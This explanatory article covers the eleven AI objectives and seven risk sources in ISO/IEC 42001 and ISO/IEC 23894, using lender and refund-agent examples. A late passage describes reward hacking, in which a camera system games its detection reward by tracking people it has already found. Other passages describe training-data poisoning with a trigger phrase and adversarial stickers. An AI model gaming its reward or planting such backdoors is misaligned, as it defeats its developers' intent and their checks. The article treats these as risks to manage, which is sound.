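# The AI Objectives and Risk Sources Listed in ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

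## What the two standards are and how their lists are used

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 are international standards for organizations that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organization uses to direct its work with AI. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing the risks of that work. Both list the same eleven objectives that an organization may set for its use of AI, such as fairness, safety and privacy. They also list the same seven possible sources of risk to those objectives, such as poor training data or a high level of automation. The lists are brief in ISO/IEC 42001 (Annex C) and longer in ISO/IEC 23894 (Annexes A and B).

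### The committee and the two documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees in which national standards bodies take part. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee responsible for AI, Subcommittee 42 (SC 42). SC 42 dates from 2017, according to ISO, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its scope is to lead JTC 1's work on AI and to advise other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2026). It also exchanges documents with dozens of other committees, including the ISO committee on risk management.

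ISO and IEC published the 26-page ISO/IEC 23894 on 6 February 2023 and the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023.

ISO/IEC 42001 differs in standing from ISO/IEC 23894 because its clauses state what an organization "shall" do. The same wording appears in the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). An auditor can check whether the organization has met each clause. Certification is voluntary. According to Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), accredited bodies carry out the audits, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The certificate covers the organization's processes, not any particular AI system.

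ISO/IEC 23894 works with "should". It contains no requirements that an organization could fail, so there is nothing for an auditor to certify.

The annexes are easy to mix up because the same letter labels different content in the two standards. An annex is normative if it is part of what the standard lays down, and informative if it only helps the reader.

| Annex | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
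|---|---|---|
| A | Reference controls (normative) | Objectives (informative) |
| B | Guidance on implementing the controls (normative) | Risk sources (informative) |
| C | Objectives and risk sources (informative) | Risk management and the AI system life cycle (informative) |
| D | Use across domains and sectors (informative) | None |

### Risk and risk source

The vocabulary of both lists comes from ISO 31000:2018, ISO's general risk management guidelines, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An effect is a deviation from what the organization expected, which may be good or bad. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or together with others.

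For example, a lender might screen loan applications with a machine learning model. Its objective is to give equally creditworthy applicants from two regions nearly the same chance of approval. One risk source is that the training data contain few past borrowers from one of the regions. The risk is the effect this may have on the objective. Approval rates may diverge, or they may turn out closer than they were under the loan officers the model replaced, and ISO 31000 would count either effect as a risk. The two lists belong together because, on this definition, nobody can identify a risk without first having an objective.

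ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty", leaving out objectives, though its clause on risk assessment mentions them. It does not define "risk source" among its terms, even though the phrase appears in the title of Annex C. The definition is available through ISO/IEC 23894, which adopts all the definitions in ISO 31000.

A note in the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894, CEN/CLC's *Information technology* (2024), warns that some standards, including safety standards, count only negative outcomes as risks, and that this difference in usage often causes confusion. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk broadly, but a note to clause 6.1.1 permits an organization to use the definition usual in its sector, including the safety definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

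ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clause structure and numbering of ISO 31000. Clause 4 covers principles, clause 5 covers the framework for fitting risk management into an organization, and clause 6 covers the process itself. Many subclauses, such as those on implementation (5.5) and evaluation (5.6), consist of one sentence that adopts the guidance in the matching clause of ISO 31000, so readers need both documents.

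ISO/IEC 23894's additions to ISO 31000 concern AI. ISO 31000 has eight principles of risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives AI-specific advice on five of them. Under the principle that risk management should be dynamic, it notes that some AI systems keep learning and so change by themselves, while laws and customers' expectations also change. Under the principle of using the best available information, it notes that the historical record on AI can be limited. Clause 6.3.1 adds a documented inventory of every place where the organization develops or uses AI. Clause 6.1 recommends paying particular attention to managing risk in each AI project, because some AI technologies are complex, opaque and hard to predict.

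### The assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 warns readers not to treat the order of its clauses as the order of work. Risk assessment (clause 6.1.2) comes before objectives (clause 6.2), but the assessment has to be "informed by and aligned with" the objectives, so in practice an organization sets its objectives first.

Under that clause, the organization sets AI objectives at the relevant functions and levels. They must be consistent with its AI policy, measurable if practicable, and documented, and the organization must monitor them, communicate them and update them as needed. For each objective, it plans what it will do, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will be complete and how to evaluate the results. The lender might set an objective that approval rates for equally creditworthy applicants in the two regions differ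 by no more than two percentage points. A note to clause 6.2 refers the reader to Annex C for a "non-exclusive list" of eleven objectives.

Next, clause 6.1.1 requires the organization to set risk criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and for assessing and treating them. The lender could decide, for example, that it will accept at most a one in twenty chance of missing its target in any quarter. The lender chooses the figure itself, since ISO/IEC 42001 contains no thresholds. Dhiman observes that what counts as unacceptable has to come from context, contracts or law. Two notes to the clause refer to ISO/IEC 23894, one for considerations on how much risk to accept and one for general guidance on risk management.

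After setting its objectives and criteria, the organization identifies risks under clause 6.1.2, which calls for a process that "identifies risks that aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". The word "aid" follows from ISO 31000's definition of risk, in which a deviation can be positive. A list of risk sources would be most useful at this step because it gives the assessor places to look. The lender, going through the seven entries, would reach the one on machine learning and think of its own limited data. But clause 6.1.2 does not refer to the risk sources. An assessor finds them only by turning to Annex C unprompted, or by following the notes in clause 6.1.1 to ISO/IEC 23894 and its Annex B.

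The organization then analyses each risk by assessing the potential consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, drawing on its AI system impact assessment (clause 6.1.4). Where applicable, it also assesses a realistic likelihood, and it determines the level of risk from these assessments. It then evaluates the results by comparing them with the criteria and ranking the risks for treatment. The lender's analysts might find a one in five chance of missing the target, which is well over the limit, and rank that risk near the top. The process must ensure that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". Clause 8.2 requires the organization to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur.

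The last step is treatment, under clause 6.1.3. The organization chooses how to treat each risk and determines which controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. The organization must then compare its controls with the 38 reference controls in Annex A, which are grouped under nine headings, to verify that it has left out nothing necessary. The lender, for example, might decide to collect more data from the neglected region and check approval rates every month. These measures correspond to the Annex A controls on data quality (A.7.4) and on operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6). The comparison might also reveal a control the lender had not considered, such as a channel through which rejected applicants can report adverse effects (A.8.3).

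The organization records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It also draws up a treatment plan, and the designated management has to approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

### What follows from the lists being informative

An organization may leave out controls listed in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and design others of its own. But it has to compare its controls with those in the annex and give a reason for each listed control it excludes.

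Nothing comparable applies to Annex C. Its opening clause, C.1, describes the annex as not "exhaustive or applicable for every organization" and leaves it to the organization to determine which objectives and risk sources are relevant. An organization does not have to explain why it leaves out an entry. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, and neither notes nor informative annexes contain requirements. A company could therefore set AI objectives that are not in Annex C, never read the seven risk sources, and still be certified, provided it met the standard's requirements.

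Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 does little to change this. In the text of the Bureau of Indian Standards, it mentions Annex C twice, in the guidance on setting objectives for responsible development (B.6.1.2) and for responsible use (B.9.3). Both mentions appear under "Other information", concern only the objectives, and describe the examples in Annex C as ones that "can be useful". B.9.3 also has a short list of its own, which includes reliability and accessibility, neither of which is an entry in Annex C. Although Annex B is normative, organizations need not justify leaving out any of its guidance. Annex D mentions Annex C once, again for objectives.

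ISO/IEC 42001 refers to the objectives in a few places, but it mentions the risk sources only in Annex C. This matters because the one compulsory comparison comes at risk treatment, after the organization has identified its risks. It tests whether the controls for those risks are complete, not whether the list of risks is complete. If the lender never notices that its data is thin, it has no such risk to treat, and its statement of applicability can still look in order. Reading the data controls in Annex A may remind someone of the problem, but only as a side effect.

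The requirement for "valid" results gives an auditor some room to ask how the organization looked for risks. An assessment of a machine learning system that never considered data quality, for example, would be hard to defend. But the auditor's argument would rest on clause 6.1.2, with Annex C only as supporting evidence, and some auditors might well pursue it further than others.

### Present status

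Both standards are now also European standards. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved ISO/IEC 23894 on 12 February 2024 and gave its members until August of that year to make it a national standard. It approved the management system standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), on 13 March 2026, with a national deadline of September 2026. CEN adopted both international texts without modification, so the lists are the same in Europe as elsewhere.

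In June 2026, ISO's list of SC 42 projects showed both standards as published (stage 60.60), with no revision or amendment of either. SC 42 had registered a project for guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 (number 42003) and had a committee draft of a technical specification on addressing risks in generative AI systems (TS 25568). It was also preparing an amendment on generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989, from which both standards take their AI terms. Both standards cite the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 by date, and for dated references only the cited edition applies, so new terms would not automatically carry over.

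## The eleven objectives

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 gives each objective one or two sentences. The order is alphabetical and implies no ranking.

### What each entry covers

Four entries in the Bureau of Indian Standards text concern effects on people and their surroundings: safety, fairness, privacy and environmental impact. Safety is the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The phrase "under defined conditions" limits this a good deal, because a system that is safe in the conditions its makers had in mind may be dangerous in others.

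On fairness, Annex C notes only that inappropriate use of AI for automated decisions can be unfair to particular people or groups. ISO/IEC TR 24368, a technical report by the same committee, gives a fuller definition. India adopted it as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023). The report defines fairness as treatment, behaviour or outcomes that respect established facts and social norms and are not affected by favouritism or unjust discrimination. Its notes add that ideas of fairness vary between cultures and generations, and that fairness is not the same as a lack of bias.

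The privacy entry concerns the harm people can suffer when someone misuses or discloses their personal data, such as health records. TR 24368 instead defines privacy as a right to decide how confidential one's information remains. A lender that secretly collected applicants' location data might harm nobody and still violate that right. The entry on environmental impact notes that AI can have good and bad effects. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 lists the emissions and water use of heavy computing as examples of bad effects, and the emissions AI can save in buildings and transport as examples of good ones.

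Robustness, security and maintainability concern the system itself. A robust system performs about as well on new data as on its training data or data from typical operations. Annex C mentions new security problems beyond those of ordinary information security without naming them. Annex B lists three: data poisoning (tampering with training data), model stealing, and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). Maintainability is the organization's ability to modify a system to correct defects or meet new requirements.

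Accountability is an objective because AI can disrupt how people are held accountable. People used to answer for their own actions, but they may now base those actions on an AI system's output. If a loan officer follows a model's mistaken recommendation, the officer, the lender and the model's supplier could each blame another. Annex C does not specify who should answer, but under control A.10.2 in Annex A, the organization allocates responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties.

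Transparency applies to both the organization and its systems. Explainability means telling interested parties, in terms they can understand, which important factors influenced a system's results.

The other two entries are resources. One is AI expertise, meaning dedicated specialists with interdisciplinary skills in assessing, developing and deploying AI. The other is the availability and quality of training and test data, since machine learning systems need data for training, validation and testing.

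### Ends, means and measures

Some of the objectives, such as safety and fairness, are worth having for their own sake, while others, such as expertise and good data, help an organization achieve something else. Both kinds fit ISO/IEC 42001, which defines an objective as a "result to be achieved" and allows it to be strategic, tactical or operational.

When means and ends are listed together, a lender could meet two objectives out of three and still fail the one that matters to applicants. It could hire the specialists and collect all the data it planned to collect, yet approve equally creditworthy applicants from two regions at different rates. However, means are easier to check early. The lender can count its records from each region before it trains a model, but it learns the real approval rates only after launch. It makes sense to set a data objective to support a fairness objective,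 and to revise the data objective if the two turn out to be weakly connected. Annex C does not link its entries in this way.

The separate list of objectives for responsible use in Annex B (B.9.3) focuses more on ends than the list of eleven does. It omits expertise, data, maintainability and environmental impact, of which only environmental impact is clearly an end.

Most entries in Annex C describe a concern without setting a target. "Environmental impact", for example, does not specify whether the impact should be increased or reduced. Safety and robustness come closest to conditions that a system could meet or fail, but the organization still has to define how to measure them.

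To set an objective for robustness, the lender first needs a measure of performance. It could take pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, and count how often the model gave the defaulter the higher risk score. A model with no skill would get half of the pairs right. Suppose the lender's model gets 80% right on its test data. The lender then has to decide what "new data" and "comparable performance" mean. Its objective might be that the model ranks at least 77% of pairs correctly for each quarter's loans, checked twelve months after approval.

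This target can be measured, but it is a poor one if the sample is small. With 100 defaults and 1,000 repaid loans in a quarter, the sampling error is nearly three percentage points by a standard approximation. A model that had not declined would miss the target by chance in about one quarter in seven. Pooling a year's loans would cut that chance to between 1% and 2%, but the lender would learn of a real decline later. The objective would also cover only approved applicants, because the lender cannot observe whether the others would have repaid.

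Annex B recommends addressing an objective at every stage of development, from requirements and data selection to training and validation. If a system cannot meet the criteria, the organization should reconsider its performance requirements or manage the deficiencies in its intended use.

### When objectives conflict

Transparency and privacy can conflict. Suppose the lender's model scores applicants by comparing them with similar past borrowers. When a rejected applicant asks why, the most faithful explanation would show the few past borrowers who most resembled the applicant and then defaulted. In a small town, the applicant might recognize a neighbour among them. Averages over a larger group would protect the neighbour's privacy but explain less about the decision.

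The CEN/CLC text of ISO/IEC 23894 advises organizations to consider how intellectual property can affect transparency, security and their ability to collaborate with others.

Annex C has no rule for such cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes specifying a coherent set of objectives as an unsolved problem when there are several objectives that may conflict and change over time. The paper is about the most capable general-purpose AI, but the lender has a small version of the same problem. One technique the paper describes, multi-criteria decision analysis, compares the options on several weighted criteria at once. This would make the lender's trade-off visible, but the lender would still have to choose the weights, and the neighbour would probably choose different ones.

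### Comparison with the committee's report on ethics

ISO/IEC TR 24368 dates from 2022, the year before both standards. It contains no requirements and does not advocate any particular set of values. It describes fourteen themes, six of which have a counterpart in Annex C.

| Theme in TR 24368 | Entry in Annex C |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness |
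| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Privacy | Privacy |
| Safety and security | Safety, security, robustness |
| Environmental sustainability | Environmental impact |
| Professional responsibility | None, though AI expertise overlaps with it |
| Promotion of human values | None |
| Human control of technology | None |
| Community involvement and development | None |
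| Human centred design | None |
| Respect for the rule of law | None |
| Respect for international norms of behaviour | None |
| Labour practices | None |

Some of these gaps matter little. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the law elsewhere by requiring the AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. The omissions of human control and labour practices are more serious.

The human control theme in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 24368 is meant to keep important decisions subject to human review. People affected by an automated decision should be able to request and receive a review, and for high-risk systems a qualified person may have to authorize each decision. The theme is based on respect for the autonomy of the people affected.

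ISO/IEC 42001 covers human oversight in Annex B. Its guidance on responsible use suggests reviewers with the authority to override a system, and it calls for organizations to consider whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all. But each organization decides where oversight belongs. Suppose the lender found that its model was more accurate and more even-handed than its human reviewers. If its objectives were robustness and fairness, it could drop human review and record no risk, because neither objective would suffer. Dropping the review would count as a risk if human control were also an objective.

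The theme of labour practices covers the use of AI to manage and monitor workers, the retraining of people whose jobs change or disappear, and collective bargaining over AI. It also covers the pay and conditions of content moderators and of outside workers who prepare training data. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions employment, staff skills and the protection needs of workers in its guidance on impact assessment. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that organizations consider how AI systems affect employment. It lists deskilling under the organization's own capabilities, as expertise the organization may lose, while TR 24368 focuses more on what workers lose.

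The list is open, so an organization can add either theme to its objectives. But people who work from a list tend to choose only what is on it, and an organization that adopted all eleven entries would have no objective for its data labellers' working conditions.

### Whose objectives define risk

The data labellers illustrate a more general objection. If risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the organization chooses the objectives, then harm to outsiders counts as a risk only if the organization chooses objectives that cover it.

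Suppose the lender's only AI objectives are lower costs and fewer defaults. Its model rejects many elderly applicants who would have repaid, because they have few digital records. The lender earns slightly less interest, but its costs and defaults stay on target. Under ISO 31000's definition, the harm to these applicants is not a risk, because it affects neither objective.

Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the risk assessment to cover consequences for individuals and societies. Clause 6.1.4 requires an AI system impact assessment to determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organization must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment.

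The first half of this reply is weak. Clause 6.1.2 requires the organization to assess the consequences that would follow "if the identified risks were to materialize", and the organization identifies those risks by reference to its AI objectives. If the lender never identified the refusals as a risk, it has no consequences to assess under that clause.

The impact assessment works much better because it starts from the system and does not depend on the objectives. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards text advises asking whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, or their human rights. It lists elderly people among the groups whose need for protection deserves attention. A lender that followed this guidance would probably find the problem. Considering foreseeable misuse widens the search further, for example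 to staff who use the model's scores to set rents on the lender's properties.

But once the lender has written the harm down, its only specific duty is to "consider" it. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the lender to set a new objective or reduce the harm. The lender sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its management accepts whatever risk remains. It may share the results of the impact assessment with interested parties "where appropriate", but it decides which parties are relevant, so it need not tell the elderly applicants.

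An auditor could object if the lender had done no impact assessment or had ignored the one it did. A lender that recorded the harm, weighed it and accepted it would have a good case that it conforms. The main outside constraint is the law, because AI objectives must take applicable requirements into account, and these may include rules against age discrimination. So the objection is right that the organization largely decides how much weight harm to outsiders gets, but the standard does not let the organization overlook that harm.

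### The safety definition and the European draft

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which gives guidance on including safety in standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. The definition of risk does not mention objectives, so a delivery robot that might hit a pedestrian poses a risk whatever its operator hopes to achieve. Ziosi and colleagues take the stages of their analysis from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 but give priority to Guide 51 on content, because it is aimed at protecting life and physical integrity.

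Adopting the Guide 51 definition, as ISO/IEC 42001 permits, would not help the lender's elderly applicants, because refusing someone a loan does not normally injure their health or damage property. A lender with a fairness objective would identify the problem under ISO 31000 but could miss it under Guide 51.

A draft European standard, prEN 18228, is meant to close this gap. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are developing it to support the European Union's AI Act. It went out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment, in May 2026, and publication is planned for March 2027. According to the scope in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the document covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

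The draft keeps the Guide 51 definition of risk but changes the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to injury or to such interference. Interference counts as harm even without material loss. In the draft's example, someone who accesses a person's information without consent interferes with the right to privacy, even if nothing else follows. This goes further than the privacy entry in Annex C, which mentions only harmful effects. Unjustified refusals that fall mainly on elderly applicants could also count as harm, since the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits age discrimination.

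A company that follows the draft cannot remove a harm from the assessment by leaving it out of its objectives, but it keeps some discretion later in the process. The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to the current values of society, but it lets providers set the criteria and specifies no acceptable levels. It may also be hard to estimate the probability and severity of an interference with rights. Ziosi and colleagues cite work that finds significant conceptual and practical problems in translating such harms into risk management terms.

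The draft is also narrower in that it is for providers, the organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service under their own name. A lender that bought its model from a vendor would usually be a deployer under the AI Act, and the draft would be meant for the vendor. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to both.

European bodies have been fairly open about the mismatch between the AI Act and the international standards. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) presents the Act as product regulation aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and that European standards were already planned for many of the gaps.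 The European trade union confederation, ETUC (2024), reported that the European committee had declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires.

Following a standard gives companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal for that purpose. CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 as European standards does not by itself give them that presumption.

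## The seven risk sources

Once an organization has set its objectives, it can use the risk sources as a list of possible causes of problems. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC 42001, Annex C describes each source in one sentence, so most of the detail is in Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 23894 also has a subclause on identifying risk sources (6.4.2.3). In the identical Australian edition, Standards Australia's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), this step comes after identifying assets and before identifying events, controls and consequences.

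### Environment, transparency and automation

Complexity of environment concerns the range of situations a system may meet. A sorting machine in a closed warehouse meets so few that its designers can prepare it for nearly all of them, while a self-driving car meets more than anyone can list. According to Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894, designers can understand an environment completely only if it is simple and predictable, or if they control it. Otherwise they cannot assume that they have thought of every relevant situation or covered it in their training and test data. A self-driving car might pass every test and still meet a situation its designers did not prepare it for, such as a truck ahead carrying traffic lights.

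The entry covers the complexity of the setting a system works in, not of the system itself. Even a small model can fail in a complicated setting. The difficulty of understanding a large neural network belongs under transparency.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the problem by restating the task. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that must not grip a person. Recognizing people is hard because they vary so much. If the arm may instead grip only certain workpieces, engineers can specify exactly what it has to recognize. The arm could still hit someone, so they would need another safeguard for that.

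A lack of transparency and explainability can harm an organization's standing with outsiders, who cannot judge a system without information about it. Annex C mentions only this effect, but Annex B adds that the organization itself needs explanations to test its system. For example, a model that reads X-rays might rely on a hospital's label in the corner of each image. It would pass tests on that hospital's images and fail elsewhere, and engineers who could not tell which features the model used would not expect this failure.

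Too much transparency also carries risks to privacy and, according to Annex B, to security, confidentiality and intellectual property. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety (whether the functions that keep a system safe work correctly), adds that too much information can confuse people. It also warns that a system can give a clear and coherent account of its decisions that is wrong or incomplete. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the Indian edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

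Transparency is both one of the eleven objectives and a risk source, so an assessor may encounter the same problem twice. If the lender from the earlier examples gives rejected applicants no reasons, it misses its transparency objective and also threatens fairness by making wrongful refusals harder to discover. It makes sense to record these as separate risks because they can have different remedies. For example, internal audits of refusals would help with fairness even if applicants still received no reasons.

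Annex C notes only that the level of automation can affect concerns such as safety, fairness and security. It does not specify whether more automation is better or worse, and either can be true. The terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 has seven levels, from no automation to autonomy. An autonomous system can change its own goals or operating domain without outside oversight. At the middle level, conditional automation, the system works by itself while a person or another external agent stands ready to take over.

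Annex B lists this handover as a risk source because the person may have too little time or not be paying attention. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to understand the road ahead. In the description of its project on controllability, BSI, the British standards body, calls for developers to consider the exact points of transfer during design and implementation.

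An attentive person can also make things worse. In an example from TR 5469, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road cannot see why the car is driving so carefully, and takes control. An organization that adds human review as a control should therefore check that the reviewers have the information they need. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) suggests that the people affected by automated decisions can help identify where human oversight is needed.

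### Data and hardware

The entry on machine learning is mainly about data. Annex C covers data quality and the collection process. Annex B explains that data can stop being representative of the cases a system handles, that obtaining and storing data can raise legal and ethical problems, and that attackers can manipulate an unsecured collection process. For example, someone who could add a few hundred labelled messages to a spam filter's training data might train it to let through any message containing a certain phrase. Ordinary tests would not reveal this unless a test message contained the phrase.

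Annex B also covers continuous learning, in which a system keeps training on data from its own use. The system may improve, but it may also move away from the behaviour the organization tested. The main text of the ISO/IEC guidance adds that this can affect an organization's ability to meet its contracts and guarantees. According to TR 5469, continued training can give too much weight to common cases and too little to rare but critical ones.

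Developers may not be able to fix such problems one at a time by improving the data. TR 5469 explains that engineers of conventional safety software usually design safeguards that do not interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. But training data added to reduce one risk can weaken what the model learned from data added to reduce another. A developer who corrects one fault by adding data therefore needs to repeat the tests for the others.

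The entry barely covers the goal of training. A developer chooses which results to reward or penalize, and a poor choice can cause harm even if the data are perfect. Annex B states that a system's behaviour depends on its algorithms as well as its data, but the problems it lists involve data and continuous learning.

The hardware entry covers defective components, such as short-circuited memory cells, and soft errors, which are temporary changes in memory or logic caused mostly by radiation. It also covers moving a trained model to a machine with less memory or processing power, and network faults and delays when a system depends on remote computers.

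The damage from a memory error depends on which bit changes. Suppose a model stores a parameter with the value 0.5 in the standard 32-bit format. Flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, which would almost never matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the value to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin the model's output. Meta (2024) warns that the growing complexity and diversity of AI hardware increase the risk of such faults. Its engineers use a measure called the parameter vulnerability factor to study how undetected errors in parameters affect different models.

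Steimers and Schneider write that AI models need far more computation and data movement than conventional software, which may make a fault more likely to lead to a failure. Redundancy within a model can suppress some soft errors, but they consider the amount hard to predict. They also describe problems with moving a model from the powerful machine that trained it to a small embedded chip, where the programming language and memory management may differ. A developer should therefore repeat the tests on the chip.

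### Life cycle and technology readiness

The life cycle entry differs from the others because it is organized by when a problem arises. Designers may fail to anticipate how people will use a system. A poorly tested update can introduce new faults, and a badly configured deployment can run short of memory or computing power. A developer may stop maintaining a system that customers still use. Many of these problems also fit under another entry, but listing them by stage helps a manager who is responsible for only one stage.

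Reuse is on the list because a system that works well for one purpose may be unsuitable for another. Annex B gives the example of a system built to identify faces in photos on a social network, which someone then uses to look for criminal suspects in surveillance footage. The new use requires much higher precision. If the system wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, checking a face against a user's 200 friends produces a false match for about one face in 50, while checking it against a police database of a million people produces about 100 false matches per face. Steimers and Schneider give a similar example of a system that might fail to recognize workers in protective equipment because its training data contained no such workers.

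The list ends with decommissioning. An organization that retires a system can lose information and expertise, and a replacement may change how the organization makes decisions. An insurer that retired its claims model after its experienced claims staff had left might have nobody who could process claims.

Technology readiness covers both new and mature technology. An organization may not know a new technology's limits or how its performance will change over time. It has more experience with mature technology but may become complacent. Annex B adds technical debt, meaning old shortcuts in a system that make later changes harder. According to TR 5469, organizations benefit from maturity only if they keep monitoring risks, training people and maintaining the system.

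Steimers and Schneider suggest judging maturity from a system's hours of operation in a similar context and the incidents reported during that time. This requires many hours of operation. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has about a one in twenty chance of running for 3,000 hours without failing, so a clean record of that length is only moderate evidence that the true failure rate is lower. The evidence is weaker still if the context has changed.

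### Two related lists

Two other lists include many of the same risk sources. Steimers and Schneider, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, drew up a list of eight by searching the research literature and comparing the results with regulations and standards. They then checked whether the list covered the technical faults behind several fatal accidents. It lacked hardware, so they added it.

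Clause 8 of TR 5469 is a review of the literature on risk factors for AI in safety functions.

| ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Steimers and Schneider | TR 5469, clause 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | Complexity of the intended task and usage environment | Complexity of the environment and vague specifications; environmental changes; learning from the environment |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Degree of transparency and explainability | Degree of transparency and explainability |
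| Level of automation | Degree of automation and control | Level of automation and control |
| Risk sources related to machine learning | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| System hardware issues | System hardware | AI hardware issues |
| System life cycle issues | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Technology readiness | Technological maturity | Maturity of the technology |
| None (security is an objective) | Security | Resilience to adversarial and malicious inputs |
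| None (fairness and privacy are objectives) | Fairness; privacy | None |

The two standards treat fairness and privacy as objectives, which fits ISO 31000's vocabulary better because unfair treatment is an outcome, not a cause. But the lack of a separate risk source for attacks on a running system is a weakness. TR 5469 describes how an attacker can make a model produce a very different output by slightly changing its input, for example by putting stickers on an object. Annex B mentions adversarial attacks only in connection with data collection.

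TR 5469 also adds vague specifications. A conventional programmer works from a description of what the program should do. In machine learning, the training data largely replace that description, which makes it hard to test whether the system does what its developers wanted. Steimers and Schneider regard incomplete specifications as a consequence of complex tasks and environments, not as a separate source of risk. This is only partly convincing, because a specification can be vague in a simple environment too. For example, a shop's instruction to its developers to "be generous to good customers" is vague even if the shop has few customers.

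Both lists include reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well on its reward function without doing what its developers intended. Both give the example of a camera system that earns rewards for detecting people, learns to keep following people it has already found, and may miss critical events elsewhere. Their remedies include an independent system that checks whether the rewards are deserved. Both also cover safe exploration, the problem that a system learning by trial and error may try something dangerous. If developers rule out dangerous actions, the system gets less data on what is unsafe. Neither Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 nor Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 mentions reward hacking or safe exploration.

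The documents overlap considerably, and some passages in TR 5469 and in Steimers and Schneider's paper are nearly identical. The paper cites drafts of both ISO/IEC documents. Steimers and Schneider also compared their list with the work of SC 42's Working Group 3. This group is responsible for TR 5469, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), and for ISO/IEC 23894, according to DIN's entry for the CEN/CLC edition. DIN also lists TR 5469 among the documents to which ISO/IEC 23894 refers. These links show that the groups knew of each other's work, but not which list came from which.

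TR 5469 contains guidance, but SC 42 is preparing TS 22440, a technical specification with the same main title. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, its first part will set requirements on risk factors, among other topics. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part closed in April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

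### A worked example

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent wrongly pays 200 of them (2%) at 40 euros each, so the retailer loses 8,000 euros a month. The retailer's risk criterion is a loss of at most 5,000 euros a month, which is 125 wrong payments, or 1.25% of requests. The risk is therefore unacceptable, and the retailer looks for causes.

| Risk source | What the retailer finds |
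|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | Nobody tested the agent on a postal strike, when customers claim refunds for parcels that later arrive |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | The agent records its decisions but not its reasons |
| Level of automation | The agent pays without review, except for large claims, where a clerk has 20 seconds per case |
| Machine learning | The training data include unusually lenient decisions from a Christmas promotion |
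| System hardware | Network connections to the carrier's tracking system sometimes fail, and the agent treats a missing record as a lost parcel |
| System life cycle | The retailer cut the return period from 60 days to 30 but did not update the agent |
| Technology readiness | The retailer has little data on how such agents fail, and staff stopped checking samples after three good months |

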